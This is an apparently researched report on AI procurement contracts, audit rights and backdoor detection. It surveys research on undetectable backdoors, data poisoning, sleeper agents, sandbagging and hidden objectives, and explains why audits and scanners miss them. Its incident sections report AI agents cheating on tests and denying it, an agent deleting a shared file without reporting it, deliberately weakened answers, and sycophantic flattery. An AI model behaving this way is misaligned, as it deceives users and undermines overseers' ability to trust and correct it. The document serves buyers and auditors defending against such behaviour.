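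EU law also requires some of this information. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The model clauses copy much of this wording, which makes the public duty a contractual one that the buyer can enforce.

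Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models or components to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A reseller that puts its own name on a high-risk system generally becomes its provider. The original provider must then cooperate and share what it knows, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. These rules deal with resellers who know little about the system better than most contracts do, though they still protect trade secrets and leave the details to negotiation.

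Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, to give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. The documentation must include the intended tasks, the number of parameters, and the type and origin of the training data. Test results go in a separate file, which the EU's AI Office can request but customers cannot. A known tendency to write insecure code looks like a limitation that the developer should document, though a developer might argue that a behaviour tied to one rare trigger does not limit the model in ordinary use. An agency that only uses the finished product has no right to the documentation, and open-source models are mostly exempt.

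Amendments agreed in 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13 and 25. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, as originally scheduled, but developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the article since August 2026.

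A city that buys a benefits system in 2026 therefore has no right to instructions for use under Article 13 and needs a contract to get them. It would still want a contract once Article 13 applies, because the buyer receives none of the money when authorities fine a company for breaking these duties. Those fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover. A coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system, so its buyer would depend on the contract even after 2027.

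### Behaviour the seller knew about, and behaviour it did not

Suppose a city buys a system that picks benefit claims for fraud checks, and the system never picks a claim containing a certain phrase. The clauses give quite different results depending on whether anyone at the supplier has noticed this.

If an engineer has noticed the problem, Amsterdam's clauses require a supplier that runs the system as a service to report the new risk. The EU clauses apply less directly, because a missed fraud costs the city money but hardly endangers anyone's fundamental rights. They still require the supplier to clearly disclose known circumstances that may affect accuracy, including this one. If the supplier has "reason to consider" that the system breaches the clauses, it must correct the fault and inform the buyer.

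In Australia, Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) describe a duty to notify the agency when harm to people or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure, occurs. If nobody has yet exploited a phrase that triggers hidden behaviour, the seller could stay silent under that clause because no harm has occurred. The Society for Computers and Law mentions only in a drafting note that the supplier might report defects or safety issues found by other customers. This should have been a clause, because another customer may well notice a hidden behaviour first. On the FactSheet, the vendor should list the phrase among the conditions in which the system works badly. If the vendor omits it, a US buyer of goods might have a claim for breach of an express warranty.

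If nobody at the supplier has noticed the trigger phrase, the buyer needs a promise about the product itself. Under Amsterdam's clauses, the supplier declares that the system works accurately and correctly, and this declaration isn't limited to what the supplier knows, so a backdoor planted by an outsider would arguably be a breach. The EU clauses require the supplier to meet accuracy levels set in an annex, which normally means an average. If the system handles 100,000 claims a year and 20 contain the phrase, wrong results on all 20 lower its accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, so it could easily stay above the agreed level.

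A security annex to the EU clauses requires the system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its behaviour, and adds that security measures may cover poisoned training data and pre-trained components. This was farsighted for 2023. But the supplier promises only an appropriate level of security and a list of measures, so it would probably not be in breach if it carried out those measures and a backdoor still got through. The words "third parties" also make it doubtful whether the annex covers tampering by the supplier's own executives or employees.

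The pro-customer version from the Society for Computers and Law contains the broadest promises. The supplier warrants that the system is fit for purpose and free from defects, and that it "will not cause any loss or damage" to the customer's data, systems or programs. If a coding assistant left flaws in an agency's software and someone exploited them, the agency could claim without showing how the behaviour got into the model. Few sellers of general-purpose models would agree to this, and the notes describe it only as an opening position for a made-to-order system.

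### The dispute over "good industry practice"

Many of the society's pro-customer duties, including those on explanation and security, require the supplier to act "in accordance with Good Industry Practice", but the definitions section leaves the parties to define that phrase. Sanchez-Graells called this the clauses' "Achilles heel". A supplier can accept wording that seems to favour the customer, then propose a technical definition that removes most of the protection. A buyer without specialists will find it hard to object, or to check later whether the supplier met the standard, especially if the supplier assesses itself.

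Sanchez-Graells made much the same criticism of the EU clauses, whose annex on accuracy contains a heading and an instruction to describe the required levels. He also worried about the light version, which in 2023 had no default terms on audit or corrective action and seemed likely to cover most purchases. His *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* includes the summary of an earlier paper, which argues that buyers who rely on industry-led standards no longer really make the rules. The paper proposes that an independent authority set binding requirements for public bodies' use of AI.

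Others think detailed standard terms can easily require too much. The Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement* warns that such clauses cannot suit every purchase and that even the EU's light version "may be overkill". Johnson Winter Slattery notes that the buyer often controls the data going into a system, so the seller may be unable to do the quality checks in Australia's clauses. Naves told the 2021 webinar that transparency can conflict with a supplier's interests and that buyers should decide case by case when to require it. The Society for Computers and Law admits that the standard of good industry practice is hard to apply in a developing industry. It recommends a precise specification, with the general standard to fill any gaps.

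Sanchez-Graells has the stronger argument on hidden behaviour. Contracts commonly define good industry practice as the skill and care of a competent company in the same business. If very few competent companies search their models for backdoors, a supplier meets that standard without searching its own. The phrase is most useful where an industry already has settled practices, as it does for backups and passwords.

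A fixed list goes out of date. Amsterdam's drafters named source code because it mattered most for the systems the city was buying, and a list of backdoor tests from 2021 would be of little use on a language model in 2026. A general standard, such as good industry practice, becomes stricter as companies improve. It therefore seems best to use both. The contract would include a dated list of tests that the supplier must run on each version, let the buyer update the list every year, and require good industry practice for anything the list omits.

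Few towns could write that list themselves. Sanchez-Graells also suggested a less drastic remedy than a new authority, a library of fully drafted options for each blank annex. A town could then copy tests written by a national laboratory instead of accepting the supplier's.

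## What tests and audits can find in a trained model, 2022 to 2026

Even a national laboratory could not write a test that finds every backdoor, and research since 2022 has shown fairly precisely what the available tests miss. These findings limit what a careful seller can promise based on testing and give buyers some idea of which kinds of access are worth bargaining for.

### A theorem about backdoors that testing cannot find

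*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back for testing. The paper proves that the company could still build in a secret way to get any application approved by changing small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and that no practical amount of testing would reveal it.

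The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which cryptographers generally believe. Under that assumption, a dishonest trainer can turn any classifier *h* into a second classifier *h′* and keep a secret key, so that:

- with the key, the trainer can change any input slightly and make *h′* give whatever output the trainer wants;
- without the key, no efficient algorithm that sends inputs to *h* and *h′* and reads the outputs can find even one input on which they differ, except with negligible probability.

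"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the chance of success shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key's length. In the proof, the tester can compare the classifier with a clean copy of *h*, which a buyer such as the bank normally doesn't have.

Seeing some altered applications does not help anyone make a new one. A bank that caught ten could show them to a court, but could not create an eleventh to demonstrate the backdoor. The backdoor also survives the usual kind of further training, so the bank could not rely on fine-tuning to remove it.

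Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple types of model, even someone with all the weights and training data cannot efficiently tell a clean classifier from a backdoored one, provided that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as researchers think. A proof that the developer ran the agreed program on the agreed data would not rule out such a backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers used in training.

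A seller could fairly point to the theorem's limits. It covers classifiers, not models that write text, and the white-box version covers only training methods much simpler than those behind a coding assistant. It shows what a dishonest trainer could do but doesn't measure how often this happens. It also applies only when the attacker controls the training process. An outsider who poisons the data lacks that control, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought backdoors planted this way would probably be detectable.

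*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models* (Draguns et al., 2024) reported backdoors that a tester could not trigger even with full access to the weights, although an inspector might still notice that the weights looked odd.

A company that resells or adapts someone else's model cannot honestly promise, based on its own tests, that the model contains no backdoor. The developer can at least promise that it did not plant one itself.

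### What a developer can learn from its training data

A developer would need to know what was in its training data to promise that nobody else had planted a backdoor in its model. A 2025 experiment by Souly and colleagues suggests how hard that is. They trained models of four sizes and found that planting a backdoor took roughly 250 malicious documents in each, although the largest model learned from more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Those documents were about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. In the main experiments the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so a subtler behaviour, such as writing code with a hidden flaw, might take more documents.

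If 250 of a developer's billion training documents are poisoned and its staff read 10,000 chosen at random, the chance that they come across at least one poisoned document is about 0.25 per cent. Banerjee and Aarne argue more generally that sampling and manual inspection become less useful as datasets grow. Automatic filters can scan every document, but they catch only what their criteria mark as unusual.

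A developer cannot rely on later safety training to remove planted behaviour, because Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that such behaviour could survive it.

### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose the agency gives its coding assistant 10,000 tasks chosen at random from its ordinary work, checks every answer, and finds no exploitable flaw. If the tasks are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>. That chance is about 5 per cent when *p* is 3 in 10,000 and lower when *p* is higher, so the agency can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because the limit is roughly 3/*n* for any large number *n* of clean tests.

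A failure rate just under the limit of 3 in 10,000 still allows about 300 failures in a million uses. The agency would need about three million clean tests to lower the limit to one in a million. Checking the answers at ten minutes each would take 500,000 hours, or roughly 250 years of full-time work for one person. These figures hold only if the reviewers notice every flaw. If they notice only half, the original limit doubles to 6 in 10,000.

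The limit applies only to tasks like the ones tested. If none of the 10,000 test tasks contains a backdoor's trigger, the assistant could still fail every time the trigger appears. The attacker also chooses when to supply the trigger, so a failure rate measured on ordinary work does not predict how often the backdoor will operate.

A seller making a named-checks promise can report this result, and can add the 3-in-10,000 limit if it says which kind of work the limit covers. The claim that "testing shows that the model is free of backdoors" goes well beyond the test results.

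### The 2025 auditing game

Random tests assume that a model's faults are accidental. An auditor can do better by looking for a particular kind of fault and following up anything odd. Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, tested how well this works in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, which scores its answers. The researchers prepared a model whose hidden aim was to exploit the supposed quirks of reward models. It had learned, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it made no sense. The researchers also made sure that the model would not readily reveal this aim.

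Four teams who knew nothing about a model's hidden aim had three days to look for worrying behaviour in the model and explain its cause. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send queries and read the answers, and it did not find the aim.

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often label. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger report that simply asking the model had a success rate of zero under realistic conditions. Their own study found that black-box audits seldom detected a narrow secret loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom the model favoured.

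The auditing game is good evidence for wider access, but it involved one model, and only one team worked without full access. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so its failure does not show which it needed more. The training data also contained documents about the quirks of reward models, which auditors could find by searching. A model trained without such documents would probably be harder to audit.

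Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a serious auditor needs both the weights and "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and tested the model. A contract that grants "full access to the model" could easily leave out that information.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

An auditing game with human teams is hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI investigator and tested it on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally.

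The investigator, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under test, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another model judged any of them right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Access it requires | Success rate |
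|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries of earlier automated test conversations | Ordinary chat | 30.9% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, without the chat format | Raw text input | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | Raw text input | 53.2% |
| Many varied opening words that the model's answer must begin with | Control over the start of the answer | 51.6% |
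| Adjusting internal activity to make answers more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without examining the model's internals. They require more than a normal chat window, though, and many hosted services do not let a customer send raw text or dictate how an answer begins. A buyer whose audit right covers only "access to the service" may be limited to the methods that succeeded about a third of the time. Volume also mattered. When the investigator had the same raw access but had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with chat alone, and it never used text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

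White-box tools did worse than these three overall, which seems to contradict the 2025 game. This may be because the tools are still immature and their output is hard to use. The human teams of 2025 also had the training data, which the AI investigator did not. On one set of models, the investigator found a hidden opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, but in 8 with labels from a sparse autoencoder. On another model, which had a habit of faking solutions to programming tests, the labels pointed almost directly at the fault, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed it.

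The tools' success depended a great deal on how the model had acquired its behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A buyer normally cannot tell which group its model resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues planted all their behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, and they note that such behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more gradually.

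The success rates are also generous because the investigator knew that each model was hiding something and could make ten guesses, whereas a buyer does not know whether there is anything to find. Since all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the benchmark cannot show how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. However, the investigator, Haiku 4.5, was a small model with a limited budget for each run, and a stronger one with several weeks would probably do better.

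When an investigator adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more honest, the model often reported faults it did not have. A report obtained this way should therefore not count as proof that the seller broke its promise. The contract could instead require the auditor to reproduce the behaviour, using the sealed version of the model if one is held in escrow.

Auditors can also fail because a model performs worse on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues asked a team to work out which of several models were deliberately doing badly on tests, and the team could not identify them with black-box access alone. A little extra training restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too. A buyer's auditor may therefore need permission to fine-tune a copy of the model, which ordinary licences often forbid.

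### Backdoor scanners and their false alarms

A bank that uses dozens of open-weight models cannot give each one a three-day audit, so it would prefer a *scanner*, a program that examines a model's files and flags likely backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced one for open-weight models in February. The scanner gets a model to reproduce memorised text, which may include poisoned training examples, and then scores fragments of that text as possible triggers. The tester does not need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour beforehand.

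*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a scanner that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. *TokenScanner* (2026) has the most useful figures on false alarms, although it covers a different product, small add-on files for image generators. The results for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

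| Scanner | Backdoored models or files it flagged | Clean ones it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's, on backdoors with a fixed output | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Fine-tune weights, after a correction | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 |
| *TokenScanner* | 96.55% | 10.95% |

These detection rates look far better than those in *AuditBench*, but the task is narrower. Microsoft's scanner mainly searches for a fixed trigger, and it may miss one that varies or depends on context. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that wrote insecure code, a behaviour closer to the agency's concern. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, making it much smaller than leading commercial models.

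*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose backdoor was triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor. The check did not test the complete scanner, and 512 short texts is a small sample. Still, a trigger that is a manner of speaking rather than a particular phrase probably leaves less memorised text to recover.

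The false-alarm figures rest on very few clean models. By the same reasoning as for the 10,000 coding tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 21 per cent when a test finds no false alarms among 13 models, and 39 per cent when it finds none among 6. Such figures can also change easily with the models tested. The scanner for fine-tuned weights got its original false-alarm rate from clean models that had all gone through the same kind of training. When the researchers tried clean models trained at a slower rate, the scanner flagged two of six as backdoored. After a correction, it flagged neither and still detected all 50 real backdoors in that run, but for one family of models the alarm threshold still depended on a single clean example.

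When backdoors are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a company scans 1,000 image add-ons, 10 of which have backdoors, with the accuracy that *TokenScanner* achieved. It will find all 10, or perhaps 9, but will also flag about 108 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten will be real. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies a less common type of language model, reports false-alarm rates of 5.2 to 7.6 per cent on clean models. A contract that treated any alarm as a breach would punish many honest sellers. A fairer contract would entitle the buyer to a closer examination at the seller's expense after an alarm, and to a refund only if the examiner can make the model misbehave.

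Another option is to monitor the model while it runs. In controlled experiments with sleeper-agent models, simple detectors trained on internal activity could predict when a model was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites scores above 99 per cent on a measure of how well such a detector ranks bad cases above good ones. Nobody yet knows whether these detectors work as well on a model trained to defeat them. For a hosted service, only the vendor can run such a detector, so the buyer would need the vendor's promise to run it and report the findings.

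### What METR learned from withheld material

In these experiments, the auditors had whatever access the experimenters gave them, but an outside auditor of a commercial developer has to negotiate for access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this several times with Anthropic in 2026, and the published terms show what access a buyer might get.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other things, the chance that its models cause catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company published the report on 14 August and raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The report calls it "very unlikely" that a model has severe unknown misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. For severe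 unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts, which is closer to a backdoor, the heading claims only that the expected harm is low. The report lists as a limitation that such forms may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects. A careful seller could likewise give separate warranties for the two kinds of misalignment.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that section. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate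 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Reviewers who read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report thought the company's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to keep some details of the monitoring private, since they could help someone evade it. But a buyer who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to know it. A customer with enough leverage should therefore ask for the internal version of such a report under a confidentiality agreement, or have an independent reviewer read it.

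Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR did make small wording changes and clarifications after the company commented. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much wider access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its conclusions depended on it, so readers at least know how much of the argument they cannot check. METR used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have passed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

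Outside access can also improve the developer's knowledge. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and that staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. If Anthropic had warranted in July that it had disclosed every such incident known to it, the warranty would have been true even though the customer would not have learned of the fourth incident.

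### What an audit clause has to specify

The audit clause should first name the access in technical terms: raw text input, control over how answers begin, the weights, the base model they came from, and permission to fine-tune a test copy. "The buyer may audit the system" leaves nearly all of this open. A copy of the model held in escrow could serve as the test copy. A vendor that will not let its weights leave its premises can let the auditor work there. The auditor should always record the hash of the weights and the system prompt that it examined.

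A reseller can pass on most of these rights only if the developer has granted them, so it should have to show that agreement before the buyer signs.

The contract should have a separate paragraph on records. The auditor should be able to search the training data or, where that is impossible, records of where it came from. It should also see internal test results, including failures, and reports of incidents with other customers. Who does the searching matters, because a vendor that selects the transcripts can leave out an important set, either by mistake, as Anthropic did, or on purpose. The vendor will object that transcripts contain other customers' secrets. An independent auditor bound to confidentiality can meet most of that objection, but a buyer who insists on reading them in person probably cannot.

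Vendors and buyers tend to overlook how much time an audit needs. METR (2026) had ten business days to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, using an API that showed the model's reasoning. It also had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. That was enough for what METR called a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research. A search for an unknown backdoor has no natural end, so the clause should set a minimum number of working days, starting when the auditor's access works, and allow more if the auditor finds something suspicious. It should also provide for a shorter audit after each change of model, similar to the GSA clause that lets federal agencies test a new model.

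An auditor's independence depends mostly on who can choose, pay and dismiss it. METR did the Mythos 5.1 work under an unpaid agreement, which removes one reason to please the developer, though an auditor may still want to be invited back. The buyer could pay a fixed fee in advance so that payment does not depend on the result. Several customers of the same vendor could also split the cost of one audit, so that a town or a small hospital could afford a thorough one. They would need the vendor's consent to share the findings.

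The vendor will usually want to control publication. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for the Mythos 5.1 *system card*, and METR approved the final text. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's training, tests, risks and known faults. Such editing may be acceptable for a public document, but the buyer should receive the complete report directly from the auditor, before the vendor can change it. If the vendor may redact the public version, the auditor should keep the right to say, as METR could in November, that there are redactions and whether the conclusions depend on the redacted material. The buyer also needs permission to show the report to its regulator and insurer, and to use it in court.

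## Undisclosed behaviour found in AI products since 2025

Since 2025, customers and independent testers have found several behaviours in commercial AI products that the sellers had not disclosed. They usually did so without access to the model's weights. Some behaviours were deliberate, and others were side effects of careless updates. Nobody has yet explained why the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned certain political topics.

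### Behaviour that someone added on purpose

In February 2025 a user of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted screenshots of its system prompt. VentureBeat reported that the prompt told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The instruction was easy to find because xAI let users read the prompt. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed it once people pointed it out. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Babuschkin also said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

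The line's purpose is clear from its wording, but the only evidence about what xAI's leaders wanted is Babuschkin's denial. An instruction that protects two named people is close to a crude secret loyalty, although any user could read this one.

Three months later somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. For a few hours on 14 May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One came from a baseball podcast asking for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI called the change unauthorised and said its review process for prompts "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that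 the company did not say what had happened to the staff involved. xAI then published its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, as The Decoder (2025) reported. By xAI's account, the change directed Grok to give a particular political answer, so somebody intended the behaviour, but outsiders do not know who or why.

OpenAI publicly defended a hidden change to ChatGPT. In early September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would pass conversations showing "acute distress" to a more suitable model. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, written by a user, dates the discovery of a wider routing system to 27 September. Technical data from the service showed that ChatGPT was sending some messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a router for "sensitive and emotional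 topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The router could switch models for a single message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

The Decoder pointed out that the behaviour went well beyond cases of acute distress. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that many of those who complained were paying subscribers who wanted to keep the model they had chosen. OpenAI's safety reason is believable, but the company had disclosed a narrower behaviour than the one it was testing.

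#### Claude Fable 5's weakened answers

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card. The card stated that Anthropic had restricted the model's help with frontier AI development, such as designing chips for machine learning or building the systems that train large models. Fable 5 openly handed requests about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. It would still answer requests about frontier AI development, but deliberately less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user.

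The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the original text, which Anthropic has since replaced. It listed three possible methods: modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and a light form of fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average number of requests, Fable 5 would have weakened roughly 30 per cent of its answers to them. They probably sent more than average, so the share would be lower, but still far above 0.03 per cent.

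AI researchers objected to the covert limits on Claude Fable 5 within hours, and some called them "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to send flagged requests visibly to its older model, Opus 4.8. A spokesperson said users would see this "every time it happens" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision.

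Nobody disputes that Anthropic intended the behaviour. According to the card, the company introduced the restriction to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, and some critics suspected a commercial motive. In a post that Willison also reproduced, Anthropic said it hid the restriction because users can probe a visible safeguard, which therefore takes longer to make robust, whereas it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner with few false alarms. That is a real advantage, but a customer who does not know that an answer is deliberately poor may build something on it, so Anthropic was right to change course.

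### Updates with effects that nobody intended

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem from user feedback and internal monitoring. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

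OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had started to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and that users can favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and chose to release the update despite the testers' doubts. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone wanted a flattering model.

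Anthropic had a comparable problem with Claude Code, its programming tool, in the spring of 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company traced complaints about the tool's quality to three unrelated changes. On 4 March it lowered the tool's default reasoning level from high to medium to make responses faster. According to LeadDev, a bug introduced on 26 March made the model repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning during a session, and on 16 April a new system prompt limited its messages between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic had corrected all three by 20 April.

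Customers noticed the decline before Anthropic could confirm it. The company said that the complaints at first looked like normal variation because each change affected different users at different times, and that its own tests did not initially reproduce the faults. It had made two of the three changes deliberately but misjudged how much they would harm the results.

That April, Anthropic also told users that it never intentionally degraded its models. Less than seven weeks later, Fable 5's original safeguards degraded the model by design for a narrow group of requests. A customer who wanted to rely on the April statement would have needed it in the contract, along with how long it applied.

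### DeepSeek-R1 and political terms

DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model in January 2025. The American security company CrowdStrike tested the raw model, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the results. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks, each combined with 121 versions of the system prompt. One version might mention that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, which was irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, 30,250 prompts in total, and used another language model to assess the security of the code. That model was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

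R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 per cent of its answers when the prompt had no added context, and in 27.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%".

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks because each version of the prompt produced only 250 answers. At 27.2 per cent, 68 of them were vulnerable, compared with the 47 or 48 expected at the usual rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap of that size in roughly three of 120 comparisons. Several related terms, including Falun Gong and Uyghurs, also led to significantly less secure code, which is more persuasive. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

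CrowdStrike did not have enough information to determine the cause, but thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. More plausibly, training the model to follow Chinese content rules had taught it to associate these terms with something bad, and this association carried over into programming. VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" regulatory compliance, which implies an intent that the tests do not show.

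Buyers of other companies' products may have the same problem. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and often found even larger effects. A vendor could truthfully say that its product runs on Llama and still pass on behaviour that came from a Chinese model.

VentureBeat also mentions a finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, that DeepSeek's models were 12 times more susceptible to *agent hijacking*, in which an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email. A buyer would want to know this too, but a model can be vulnerable to attack without anyone having planted a behaviour in it.

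### Agents that cheat

An AI agent may also cheat at its work without being trained to. In *reward hacking*, the agent takes a shortcut that makes a task look finished, for example by tampering with the test that checks the result. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A buyer therefore cannot rely on asking the agent whether it cheated.

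In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

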